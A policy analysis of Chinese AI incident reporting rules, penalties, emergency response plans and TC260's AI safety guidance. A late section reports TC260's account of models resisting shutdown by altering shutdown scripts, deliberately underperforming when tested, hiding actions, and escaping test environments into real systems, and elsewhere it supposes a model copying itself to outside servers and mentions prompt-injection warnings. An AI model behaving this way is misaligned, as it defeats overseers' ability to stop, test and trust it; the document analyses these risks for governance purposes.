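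Article 10 of the State Council's regulations on network data security (*网络数据安全管理条例*) requires a company that discovers a security flaw in its product or service to fix it, tell users and report it. If the flaw endangers national security or the public interest, the company must report it within 24 hours. A chatbot that gives reliable instructions for making a pathogen arguably has such a flaw. But the regulations are about protecting data, so a developer could argue that a "security flaw" means a weakness that lets somebody attack the product or steal its data. MIIT's platform is for conventional software vulnerabilities, so it clearly covers a bug in the software around a model but might not cover a jailbreak that relies only on clever wording.

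The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services come closest to a reporting duty for misuse. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the competent department. If the provider discovers someone using the service for illegal activity, it must warn them or restrict or end their access, and must also keep records and report. 贵州广播电视台's *公安部网安局公布2起拒不履行信息网络安全管理义务罪典型案例* (2026) quotes a similar duty in Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law, for illegal information that users post.

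If a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, its provider would therefore very probably have to report it, even though it may not count as a cybersecurity incident. But the provider must first discover the answer or the misuse, and the Interim Measures set no deadline in hours. They also do not separate a possible mass-casualty plot from the routine illegal content that a large chatbot service finds every day, so an urgent report could join the same queue as trivial ones.

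Suppose a developer learns at 09:00 on a Monday that hackers have used a flaw in its chat software to copy the records of 1.2 million users. It has until 13:00 to report to the provincial CAC, until 09:00 on Tuesday to report to the police and until Wednesday to report the flaw to MIIT. Meanwhile, it must decide whether to notify the users. If it sends the CAC an incomplete report at 13:00, it has 72 hours, until 13:00 on Thursday, to provide the remaining details.

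### Penalties and leniency

The Reporting Measures set no fines. The penalties come mainly from the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 27 requires operators to have an emergency plan, use it when an incident happens and report the incident. Article 61 sets the penalties for failing to do so. The two lower penalty levels below come from the text in 新华网's *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案* (2026), and the maximum comes from JETRO.

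| Circumstances | Company | Individuals directly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach | Warning and order to correct it; possible fine of 10,000–50,000 yuan | None specified |
| Refusal to correct it, or harm to cybersecurity | 50,000–500,000 yuan | 10,000–100,000 yuan |
| The gravest harm to cybersecurity | Up to 10 million yuan | Up to 1 million yuan |

The old law was much milder. Under its terms, quoted in the Beijing police's penalty guide *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*, a company that failed in these duties received only a warning unless it refused to correct the problem or caused harm, in which case it was fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. Only managers could be fined personally, up to 50,000 yuan. The amended law also covers other directly responsible staff, which could include the engineer or security officer who decided not to report.

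Under the Reporting Measures, operators and responsible individuals face heavier penalties if a late, incomplete, false or concealed report leads to serious harm. Because the CAC cannot raise statutory penalty limits through its own measures, "heavier" presumably means closer to the top of the existing range. A late report that does no serious harm can still bring an ordinary penalty.

Under Article 45 of the Data Security Law, a company that refuses to correct a failing or causes a large leak faces a fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan, and regulators can suspend its business or revoke its licences. The Cybersecurity Law's maximum fine for failing to manage illegal information is also 10 million yuan, as Jin Xin explains in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026) in the *People's Daily*.

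Prison is possible only in narrower circumstances. Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law, which 贵州广播电视台 also quotes, applies when a network service provider ignores a regulator's order to correct a failure and this causes serious consequences, such as the mass spread of illegal information or the loss of criminal evidence. The maximum sentence is three years. In the two cases the broadcaster describes, neither of which concerned a failure to report an incident, courts gave company heads suspended sentences of eight months.

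The Reporting Measures also let regulators reduce or waive a penalty if the operator had taken reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively limited the harm and reported on time. This is a weak promise, because the operator must meet all four conditions and the regulator can still refuse.

Companies may get firmer protection from the Administrative Penalty Law, which Article 73 of the amended Cybersecurity Law now refers to. Under the articles quoted by JETRO, authorities must reduce the penalty for anyone who removes or lessens the harm on their own initiative, or who admits to a violation that the authorities did not know about. They must not impose a penalty if the violation was minor, was corrected promptly and did no harm. A developer that finds its own security failure therefore has some reason to report it, although it would still be giving regulators evidence against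 itself.

### Enforcement since November 2025

Authorities have started to punish organisations for failing to report. In September 2026 the CAC published ten cases in *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). One involved a Shanghai electronics company that had ignored a weak administrator password since 2020. In April 2026 attackers planted malicious code in its website, which led search engines to show large amounts of illegal content. The CAC fined the company partly because it had not activated its emergency plan or reported in time, but did not disclose the amount.

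The police published a similar case that month in 新华网's *公安机关深入开展“护网—2026”专项工作 全力强化网络空间安全保护和综合治理* (2026). Criminals used the text-message service of a credit centre in Nanchang to send more than 140,000 gambling messages to over 70,000 phone numbers. The centre did not activate its emergency plan or report the incident, and police punished both the centre and a manager. The published facts meet none of the numerical thresholds in the CAC's annex. Police may therefore be enforcing the Cybersecurity Law's general duty more broadly than the Reporting Measures suggest, although the case could also have met one of the annex's catch-all criteria.

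The authorities did not cite the Reporting Measures by name in either case. The police counted about 38,000 administrative cases in their 2026 campaign against failures to protect networks, data and personal information, but did not say how many involved late or missing reports.

Two of the CAC's ten cases concerned AI services. A company in Sichuan had failed to label AI-generated content, and the CAC took its mini program offline. A company in Jiangsu had offered access to several large models through two websites without a security assessment, and the CAC gave it a warning. Neither case was about an incident. So far, the published enforcement against AI companies has concentrated on labelling and on the steps they must take before launch.

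The CAC does not appear to have published a count of reports to the 12387 hotline. The 17.4 million online complaints reported for September 2026 in *今年9月全国受理网络举报1740.5万件* (王, 2026) are a separate count. They came from the public and concerned pornography, gambling, rumours and other content, and most went to the platforms themselves.

### What the duties leave out

The Interim Measures on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so these organisations do not have to report illegal content or misuse. The Reporting Measures still apply to a company that trains a model without releasing it, because a company that owns servers is a network operator. It would have to report a sufficiently serious theft of the model's weights. But if its own staff used the model to plan an attack, and no network or data was harmed, neither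 set of rules would clearly require a report.

Coverage of internal testing is similarly uneven. In one of the cases police published in October 2026, a company in Quanzhou had left a test server for its telephone system running after the tests ended, and attackers took it over to make calls. The police punished the company and warned others not to assume test environments are risk-free. An AI developer's test servers therefore need proper protection, and a break-in there could be reportable. A worrying test result that harms nothing outside the test is only a near miss, which the Reporting Measures generally do not cover. The rules on product flaws might apply if the model were already in a public product, but they would be hard to apply before release.

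The new language on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law places no direct duty on companies, JETRO's guide concludes, so it does not close these gaps.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to cover with reporting rules. Once a user has copied the model, the developer neither owns nor manages the network it runs on and usually cannot see what the user does. A hospital has to report if its copy fails, but when a criminal runs a copy at home, perhaps no one with a duty to report will know. The developer might still learn that people are misusing the model or that its safeguards are easy to remove, but the Reporting Measures would not require it to report this unless its own network had been harmed. MIIT's vulnerability rules could apply if downloadable weights count as a "network product", which is uncertain, but reporting a vulnerability would not recall the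 copies already in use.

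## Which emergency plans would be activated, and who commands under them

The government's emergency plans determine who commands the response to an incident. For an AI incident that harms networks or data, officials would most likely use the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Response Plan of 2017. Under that plan, a national headquarters commands the response to the most serious incidents, and provinces and ministries handle the rest. The National Overall Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 covers all kinds of emergencies and sets the general rules on command. Neither plan has a procedure specifically for AI incidents.

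### Where AI appears in the overall plan

The overall plan mentions "artificial intelligence security" (人工智能安全, which can also mean AI safety) only once, as the last item on the monitoring list in section 3.2.1 of Xinhua's text. Under the plan, local authorities and government departments should share monitoring information, look for early signs of an emergency, and propose warnings and countermeasures. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, also places the phrase in the section on risks to monitor.

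Zhang and colleagues describe the list as areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention". The phrase comes from the same sentence of the plan, but there it means that officials should combine monitoring by specialists with monitoring by the public. This is easier to picture for landslides, where villagers can watch a slope, than for AI.

Section 1.3 does not list AI among the types of emergency, and section 2.1, which names the departments that coordinate the response in particular fields, does not mention it either. Both sections include network data security, the item just before AI on the monitoring list, and section 2.1 gives its coordination to the CAC. The drafters may have left AI out because they expected AI incidents to fit the existing types, or because they had not agreed on who should lead. Space objects and the movement of crowds are also on the monitoring list but are not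 types of emergency in section 1.3.

If officials in Zhejiang noticed a model copying itself to outside servers, under section 3.2.1 they would share the information and propose a warning, but they would have to look elsewhere to find out whose plan to activate. The section also does not specify which department should monitor AI.

Still, the plan can apply to an AI incident, because each list in section 1.3 begins with "mainly include" and so is not exhaustive. Xinhua calls its text the plan's "main contents", so the full document could contain more about AI. But the published text names five departments and their fields, and it would be odd to leave out a sixth.

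### Command under the overall plan

Provinces command the response to the two highest grades of emergency "in principle", but if necessary, an existing national command body can take over, or the Party leadership and the State Council can approve a new one.

The leadership could create a new command body to deal with a rogue model without first writing an AI emergency plan. Its members would come from Party, government and military departments and from the affected regions, and the leadership would choose an official to head it. The leadership could also send a working group or set up a forward command post. For an AI incident, the best place for the post might be the developer's offices, since the people who understand the model would be there.

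A national command would settle requests from local governments, move resources between regions and bring in specialists. The central department responsible for the field would handle everyday coordination, but for AI, someone would first have to decide which department that is.

Several provisions support early action. Under section 3.3.1, an event that could grow into one of the two highest grades requires an immediate report, even if it does not yet meet the grading standards. Officials must start a response when they judge that an emergency is about to happen. Under section 3.3.2, they must also raise the response level "decisively" for extreme events that are improbable, highly dangerous and unusual. Loss of control over a frontier model fits that description well, so these provisions could justify a response to a near miss that the Reporting Measures do not cover.

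However, they do not trigger a response automatically. The overall plan leaves the exact conditions for each national response level to more specialised plans, and it sets no technical threshold for AI, such as a model copying itself or resisting shutdown. An official who wanted to act early would have to argue that the danger was serious enough, probably using evidence from the developer.

The government would also control much of what the public heard. Officials should normally hold a press conference within 24 hours. In a national response, either the national command or the Party's Central Propaganda Department, working with the lead department, organises the release of information. After a particularly major emergency (the highest grade), the State Council sends an investigation team, or the leadership authorises a department to lead one. The investigators' conclusions can be a basis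 for compensation and punishment.

### The 2017 cybersecurity plan

The CAC circulated the cybersecurity plan to governments in early January 2017 and published it on 27 June, according to *National Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan Released Publicly*, a notice from USITO, an American technology trade group. The plan implements the Cybersecurity Law's requirement for a national emergency mechanism.

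China's emergency cybersecurity plan divides incidents into six categories. One is malicious software, which China Daily's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017) mistranslates as "pernicious procedural incidents". The others, which the mining university's plan copies, are network attacks, damage to information, equipment failures, disasters and "other" incidents. An AI-run hacking campaign would be a network attack. An AI agent that deleted a hospital's records by mistake is harder to place, but "other" would cover it.

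The 2017 cybersecurity plan may not cover dangerous content. Cangxi county's cybersecurity plan, from Sichuan province, lists "information content security" incidents as a type of cybersecurity incident but, like the university's plan, leaves them to separate rules. If the same division applies nationally, a chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent would probably not activate the 2017 plan, as long as no network or data was harmed. The CAC might still coordinate the response, because the overall plan also makes it responsible for "information security" emergencies.

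#### Warnings

The plan's four warning colours (Gadgets 360, 2017) match those in the Emergency Response Law. Each colour corresponds to a grade of incident that has happened or may happen, so officials can issue a warning before damage occurs.

Provinces and ministries can issue orange, yellow and blue warnings for their own region or industry. The CAC's national cybersecurity emergency office issues all red warnings and any warning that covers several provinces, departments or industries. This office would probably issue any warning about a widely used AI model, regardless of colour, because the model's users would be spread across the country.

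Under a red warning, the office works with outside experts to track the threat and prepares a response. The affected provinces and ministries keep staff on duty around the clock, and national technical teams stand by with their equipment and software.

#### Response levels

The four response levels match the four grades of incident.

| Response level | Grade of incident | Who starts it | Who commands |
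|---|---|---|---|
| I | Particularly major | National authorities; the plan does not name the decision-maker | A national headquarters |
| II | Major | The province or ministry concerned | Its own emergency command |
| III and IV | Relatively major and ordinary | The affected region or department | The same region or department, under its own plan |

At Level I, the headquarters makes the main decisions, and the provinces and ministries carry them out. They also send staff to the CAC's emergency office, which works around the clock and collects their updates. When the danger has passed, the office recommends ending the response, and the headquarters approves the recommendation.

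At Level II, the province or ministry stays in command. It keeps the emergency office informed and can ask the office to arrange help from other regions or from the national technical teams. The leak of 12 million chatbot users' records is a major incident, so it would not normally lead to a national headquarters being set up.

The grade in a company's report may also differ from the grade that officials use for the response. The Reporting Measures define grades largely by figures, while the 2017 cybersecurity plan describes them in words. Under Cangxi's plan, which uses similar language, an incident reaches the highest grade if important networks suffer especially severe losses that paralyse systems on a large scale, or if it meets another listed condition. An AI developer that lost 100 million yuan in an incident that paralysed no systems would have to report it as particularly major, but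 officials could reasonably decide against a Level I response.

#### Who does what

The CAC coordinates the national response under the Party's cyberspace leadership. MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the state secrets authority each handle incidents within their own remit. At Level I they would all work under the headquarters.

The CAC sets the standards for recognising national technical teams. The Star's *China rolls out national cyber threat response plan* (2017) reports that provinces must also build expert response teams. CNCERT would be an obvious source of help in an AI incident. But most of these technical teams have trained for malware and network failures, and the national plan does not require them to include anyone who can examine a model's behaviour.

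The plan also requires departments to open international communication channels when a sudden international threat appears, Gadgets 360 reports. This could be essential if a model copied itself to servers abroad, because Chinese officials could not order a foreign company to shut those servers down.

It is unclear whether the CAC has revised the plan since 2017. No replacement appears to be public, and in 2023 Cangxi county still cited the plan as a basis for its own. However, officials had the original plan for more than five months before the public saw it, so a new version could be circulating inside the government.

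### MIIT's plans for the internet, data and factories

MIIT issued its own plan for public internet emergencies on 14 November 2017. China Justice Observer's *Contingency Plans on Public Internet Safety Emergency* lists it as still valid. The plan covers telecoms operators, domain name bodies and internet companies that serve the public, so it should cover a company that runs a public chatbot.

Some of its thresholds are easier to apply than those in the 2017 cybersecurity plan. USITO's *MIIT Issues Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan for Public Internet* gives examples of the highest grade:

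- most internet users in the country cannot get online;
- the system that directs traffic to Chinese (.CN) web addresses slows dramatically;
- the information of more than 100 million users leaks;
- a virus breaks out across the country.

The plan also covers incidents that have not yet caused serious harm but could. A self-spreading program written by an AI model could therefore fall under MIIT's plan before it had done enough damage for a company to report it to the CAC.

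CMS's *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents* describes an emergency response office within MIIT that coordinates industry regulators and local authorities under the leadership of the CAC and MIIT. A Level I response begins after a national decision or with the approval of MIIT's leading group, which then takes command. The office decides whether to start a Level II response and commands it. The provincial communications administrations, which regulate telecoms locally, do the same at Levels III and IV. CNCERT and other professional bodies monitor threats and give technical support under the plan.

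A second MIIT plan covers data security in industry, telecoms and software. It would fit better if thieves copied a model's weights without disrupting any service. In the consultation draft of this plan, MIIT supervises and guides the provincial authorities under the overall coordination of the "national data security coordination mechanism", which the Data Security Law places under the Party's national security leadership. But the overall plan has the CAC coordinate network data emergencies. Officials could therefore escalate the theft of a frontier model to the top of government by two routes, and the published plans do not specify which takes priority.

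Factories have separate guidance, MIIT's *工业控制系统信息安全事件应急管理工作指南* (2017), which covers incidents in industrial control systems. It requires a company to act at once to limit the damage and restore the system. A company that lacks the staff or skills can ask the authorities above it to arrange technical help. MIIT guides and supervises the company's response, and can send a team to direct and coordinate the work on site. The company must send MIIT a written summary within 30 days of the end of the response.

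This guide would suit an incident in which an AI model disrupted a chemical plant's controls. It would not be enough if a tank exploded, because the fire service, hospitals and work-safety officials would also need to respond, and MIIT does not command them.

### How a sectoral plan gives way to a national one

When an incident becomes a national emergency, a ministry's staff continue to deal with the companies they regulate, but they take orders from a higher command. MIIT's plan already places the ministry under the CAC's overall coordination, so forming a national headquarters would strengthen that relationship.

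Suppose an AI agent releases a self-spreading program that disables the customer systems of an internet company in Guangdong. The company activates its own emergency plan, and the provincial communications administration begins a Level III response. The program then spreads to several provinces, so MIIT's emergency office raises the response to Level II and takes command. So far, the incident mainly affects the telecoms and internet industry.

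The next day, payment systems and hospital networks fail across the country. MIIT does not regulate banks or hospitals, so its plan is no longer enough. National authorities would probably treat the incident as particularly major, start a Level I response under the 2017 cybersecurity plan and form a headquarters. MIIT would still tell telecoms companies which traffic to block, but the headquarters would decide, for example, whether to restore hospital networks before payment systems.

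If patients began to die, the emergency would extend beyond networks, and the leadership could use the overall plan to form a broader national command that included health officials and the police. The cybersecurity headquarters would presumably work under this command, though the overall plan does not describe how an existing headquarters would fit into a new one.

Every step in this example requires someone to notice that the situation has changed and raise the grade. Floods and epidemics also get worse quickly, but officials can usually see which places will be hit next. A program that spreads through software could reach distant provinces at the same time, before the first province has finished grading the incident. For fast-moving AI incidents, it would often make more sense to go straight to national command than to work up through the levels, and the overall plan's provision on extreme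 events gives officials grounds to do so.

The overall plan requires plans at different levels to be consistent, and a department that drafts a national specialised plan must consult the Ministry of Emergency Management before seeking approval. These rules make open contradictions between plans less likely, but they do not give the ministry command of a cybersecurity incident.

### Chongqing and other local plans

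Chongqing's overall plan, which replaced a 2007 version in June 2026, shows how the national arrangements work locally. It classes cybersecurity incidents as accidents. The city's Party cyberspace office coordinates the response to cybersecurity, network data and information security emergencies, as the CAC does nationally. The office would therefore probably coordinate the response if hackers used an AI model to attack the city's networks.

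The city's general command body has overall command and can set up specialised commands for particular kinds of emergency. When an on-site command is needed, its chief has overall responsibility for the scene, and separate groups handle tasks such as rescue, public order and managing public opinion.

The role of the Party cyberspace office would vary with the response level. At Levels I and II, a specialised command forms a headquarters, plans the response, moves resources and releases information. At Levels III and IV, the department leading the response sets up a joint working group and advises the district or county where the incident happened. For a cybersecurity incident, that department would presumably be the Party cyberspace office. The district or county would command the response to a relatively major or ordinary incident, though its officials might have little technical expertise.

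Under Chongqing's plan, the regulators responsible for work safety lead the response to accidents in fields such as electricity, gas, transport and hazardous chemicals. If an AI model crashed a gas network's control system and caused an explosion, the gas safety regulator would have a strong claim to lead the physical response, while the Party cyberspace office coordinated the investigation of the software. The plan does not specify which of them would decide whether to keep the model running during repairs, so the city's general command might have to settle the question.

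Shanghai also gives its Party cyberspace office the main coordinating role. Under the version of the city's cybersecurity plan translated in Shanghai Municipality (2019), the office plans, coordinates and organises the response. The responsible leaders of the city's cyberspace commission choose the commander-in-chief, and the specialist teams work under a municipal emergency headquarters.

Smaller places adapt the national model too. The cybersecurity plan of Guangyuan, a city in Sichuan, has three response levels instead of the national plan's four, so a "Level III" response there may not mean the same thing as it does in Beijing. Cangxi, a county in Guangyuan, bases its plan on national, provincial and county documents, including the national overall plan that the 2025 version replaced. A nationwide AI incident would involve many such plans, and some would be out of date.

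### The revisions that began in 2026

China is now updating many of these plans. In March 2026, the Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau told the city's departments and districts that a new national round of writing and revising emergency plans was fully under way (*上海市应急管理局关于开展本市新一轮应急预案修订工作的通知*). The notice does not name the national plans involved, so it does not show whether the 2017 cybersecurity plan is among them.

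Shanghai required departments to assess every specialised city plan at least two years old by the end of March. This would have included its 2019 cybersecurity plan, unless the city had already replaced it. Departments should normally finish any necessary revisions by the end of 2026, and must adjust their timetables as the national plans change. Districts have until the end of December to revise their overall plans.

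Departments must use real cases and the results of drills to decide what to change. This would be a good chance to test how the plans handle AI, for example with a drill in which a developer cannot explain or stop a model's behaviour. But the notice does not mention AI, and it lets departments choose the cases.

The overall plan does not call for a separate AI emergency plan, and it is unclear whether any department is drafting one. TC260's guide to emergencies in generative AI services is non-binding, so it cannot give anyone command over government agencies. An official AI plan could do that, or the CAC could add AI incidents to a revised cybersecurity plan. Revising the cybersecurity plan would probably be quicker, because the CAC's emergency office and the procedure for forming a headquarters already exist. But it would work less well for an AI-assisted biological attack, which might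 not disrupt networks.

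## What the AI-specific guidance says about emergencies

China's leaders and regulators have addressed AI emergencies directly, but mainly in speeches and guidance. The most relevant guidance comes from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. Its AI Safety Governance Framework (the Governance Framework) surveys the risks of AI and recommends ways to manage them, and a new version has come out every September since 2024. TC260's September 2025 guide to security emergencies in generative AI services (the Response Guide) is a manual for the companies that run them. Neither is binding, but they give the clearest picture of what regulators would expect from a company whose model had caused harm.

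### Xi's instruction

In April 2025, Xi called for an AI emergency system made up of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. He repeated the call on 17 July 2026 as keynote speaker at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference*, 2026). Premier Li Qiang had spoken at the two previous conferences. Xi's decision to speak himself underlined the government's focus on AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments from a Stanford University project.

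Two months later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) listed the same three parts in the same order. Its principle 1.5, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. It adds that AI must always remain under human control.

Chinese officials often build policy documents around a leader's phrases, so the repetition is good evidence that the instruction is still a priority. It also suggests that the work is unfinished, because seventeen months after Xi spoke to the Politburo, TC260 was still describing the system as something for China to build.

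China has made similar points abroad. *AI Safety in China*'s *Special Edition* notes that the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released by the organisers of the 2025 conference, includes emergency response among its safety proposals. On a visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi said that AI must stay under human control. Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that after the visit, the White House announced plans for a communication channel between the two governments for incidents involving "super intelligence". The channel could help if a dangerous model spread across borders, but Beijing can only pass on what it knows, so the channel would still depend on Chinese developers telling their own government.

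Chinese experts disagree about how urgent the worst cases are. *AI Safety in China* #24 covers a report that proposes international emergency protocols for catastrophic AI risks and a state-affiliated think tank that ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

The NPC Standing Committee added an article on AI, Article 20, when it amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Under this article, as *AI Safety in China* #23 summarises it, the state will:

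- support AI research and development, and the supply of data and computing power;
- improve ethical rules for AI, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight;
- promote new ways of managing cybersecurity, including with AI.

Article 20 places all of these commitments on the state. It does not require a developer to watch its models for dangerous behaviour, write an emergency plan for AI, report an incident or near miss, or make sure it can shut a model down. It also does not assign the monitoring to any agency. The newsletter describes Article 20 mainly as a policy signal. Its placement in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity backs up this reading.

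A ministry might still try to cite Article 20 as the legal basis it needs to impose new duties on companies. That argument would be weak, because a general promise to strengthen oversight doesn't require companies to do anything. Article 27, which already requires network operators to have emergency plans and report incidents, would be a firmer basis, but only for events that count as cybersecurity incidents.

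The newsletter describes Article 20 as part of a broader approach in which China adds AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

### Three versions of the Governance Framework

| Version | Released | Who organised the drafting | Main additions | Relevance to emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260 | A first survey of AI risks | Recommends tracking incidents, sharing information, and having plans and drills |
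| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | CNCERT | More detailed risk categories and principles for grading risks | Helps identify in advance which systems need the most care |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260, with two CAC bodies among the drafters | Separate treatment of agents and robots | Describes models that resist shutdown or attack systems on their own |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) already contained most of the basic ideas. It recommended tracking vulnerabilities, threats and incidents across AI products and services, and setting up a way for developers and providers to report and share them. It also recommended an emergency response mechanism with plans and drills. Under the framework, providers should promptly report incidents and vulnerabilities to the competent authorities, and users in important sectors should be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional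 methods after an accident.

On paper, version 1.0 asks for broader reporting than the Reporting Measures do, because it covers vulnerabilities as well as incidents. A provider that followed it would therefore report some near misses. But it does not specify which authority is competent, how serious a vulnerability has to be or how quickly to report it, and nobody can punish a provider for ignoring it.

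Version 2.0 was drafted closer to the people who handle incidents. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that CNCERT organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, list Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors, alongside influential technical bodies close to the government. They think the document could become a foundation for later policy because such a broad group contributed to it.

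The main changes were a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. These risk grades differ from the incident grades in the emergency plans. In version 3.0, a system's risk grade depends on how intelligent it is and on where and how widely people use it. An incident's grade depends mainly on the harm it causes. For example, a simple chatbot with a low risk grade could cause an incident of the highest grade by leaking 100 million people's records.

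TC260 has taken catastrophic risks seriously since version 1.0 of its Governance Framework, in which *AI Safety in China* #17 found a substantial treatment of frontier risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the Framework recognises loss of control and the misuse of models to build weapons of mass destruction. The Framework also calls for consensus-based guidelines on catastrophic AI risks. Version 3.0 repeats this goal, but as a subject for active research, so the guidelines presumably do not exist yet.

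#### What version 3.0 expects of companies

Version 3.0 has separate safety guidelines for model developers, those who build and deploy applications, operators, and users. This division could help in an emergency, because the company that trained a model is often not the one running it. The developer may be the only one able to retrain the model, while the operator can immediately cut the model's access to a customer's systems.

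Companies should build safety requirements into every stage from design to retirement and improve their emergency procedures so that they can detect, locate and deal with problems, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Locating problems is probably the hardest of these three tasks. In its list of risks, TC260 notes that the opacity of AI algorithms makes faults difficult to correct quickly or trace to their source.

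Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, told CCTV News that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, also spoke to CCTV News and described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Such tests could reveal a near miss before a model reached the public, though the company would not necessarily have to report it.

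The broadcaster's clearest example of sharing information about incidents comes from Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, who suggested that industry associations could send incident notices and other useful knowledge to their members' customers and to security firms. This would help a hospital learn that another hospital's AI system had failed. But an association can only circulate what companies choose to tell it, and a developer may be reluctant to publicise a failure that its competitors could use against it.

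Open-weight models remain a problem because, as TC260 acknowledges, users can remove or weaken the safeguards and nobody can update or repair every copy at once.

### Agents that attack without warning

The most striking change in version 3.0 is its account of what AI models may do on their own. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that refused to stop when users told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue their tasks. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some exploited flaws in a test environment to escape it and break into real external systems, apparently to improve their scores.

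TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control models, interrupt them and test their safety. Version 1.0 advises users in important sectors to be ready to switch to manual methods. Switching to paper records will keep a hospital running if an AI system crashes, but if the system is still working and resists shutdown, staff also need a way to stop it that the model can't alter, such as cutting its network access from separate equipment.

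In Section 2.2.3, TC260 applies the same concern to cybersecurity. An agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, form an intention to attack and carry out the whole attack by itself. TC260 says that in severe cases this could cause large-scale cybersecurity incidents without warning. The danger is greatest when an agent can use the network, run programs and handle files, but its developer has not restrained, isolated or monitored it well enough. A mistake in the model's reasoning can then become a real action.

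An agent that begins an attack in the middle of an ordinary task is a hard case for an emergency system that relies on early warnings. Under the 2017 cybersecurity plan, officials can put technical teams on standby once they see a threat coming, but such an agent might give no sign beforehand. The first useful alarm would probably come from the company's own monitoring, and its engineers might have to contain the attack before any official had received a report.

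Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explains the new emphasis in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He says that since late 2025, large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so an agent's online actions can now have physical effects. Version 3.0 also covers robots, where a fault in one machine could spread through a warehouse or a group of vehicles. Such an accident could require both software specialists and ordinary rescue services.

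TC260 lists all of this among the risks, which helps officials prepare but does not create a duty to report. The Reporting Measures most likely still leave out a near miss in which a model only disabled its shutdown script in a laboratory, even though version 3.0 describes exactly this behaviour as a danger.

Existing Chinese institutions have already issued some warnings about AI agents. In early 2026 an agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. *AI Safety in China* #26 reports that MIIT issued an early warning about certain versions through its vulnerability database on 5 February, and that CNCERT warned in mid-March about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In May the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, jointly published a policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first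 policy framework for AI agents* calls it the country's first systematic treatment of them.

The OpenClaw warnings are encouraging because the agencies could issue them without waiting for a special AI emergency plan. But the warnings concerned conventional security weaknesses and attacks on the agent by outsiders, which these agencies know well. It would be much harder to warn the public about an agent that might start an attack by itself.

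### What the Response Guide covers

The Response Guide is more practical than the Governance Framework. TC260 opened a draft for public comment on 18 December 2024, for less than two weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. It released the final text on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of the Governance Framework. The guide is one of a series of "practice guides". Another in the series, TC260's January 2026 draft guide to using AI safely, describes them as technical documents that explain standards and offer practical guidance.

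#### Three or ten types of incident

Accounts of the Response Guide differ on how many types of incident it covers. *AI Safety in China* lists three, while MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten.

Ten is probably the formal number. The Response Guide seems to follow GB/T 20986-2023, the recommended national standard for classifying and grading cybersecurity incidents, which has ten categories: malicious software, network attacks, data security, information content, equipment failure, breaches of operating rules, security hidden dangers, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and other incidents. According to LexisNexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), the Response Guide considers an incident's cause, threat, attack method and harm. The national standard classifies incidents in the same way,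 and it also uses the same three factors to judge severity. The newsletter's three types are therefore likely to be the categories that matter most for AI services:

- Content security incidents involve harmful or illegal output, including explanations of how to hack into systems or steal data.
- Data security incidents include leaks, tampering and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from.
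- Cyberattacks include tampering with the model itself and flooding the service with requests until it stops working.

None of the ten categories clearly fits loss of control. In the national standard, "abnormal behaviour" mainly means unusual access and network traffic, despite its broader-sounding name. If a company's model copied itself to outside servers, the company could classify the incident as a network attack, even though the attacker would be its own model.

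The content category makes the Response Guide broader than the Reporting Measures, which probably do not cover a dangerous answer from a chatbot that is otherwise working normally. The Response Guide treats hacking instructions as an incident, so a provider could reasonably treat instructions for making a nerve agent the same way. This is an argument by analogy, because *AI Safety in China* found no mention of dangerous misuse other than cyberattacks.

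#### Three factors and four levels

A provider judges an incident's severity by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Under GB/T 20986-2023, the same business loss counts for more when the affected system is more important. Serious social harm alone can put an incident in a high grade.

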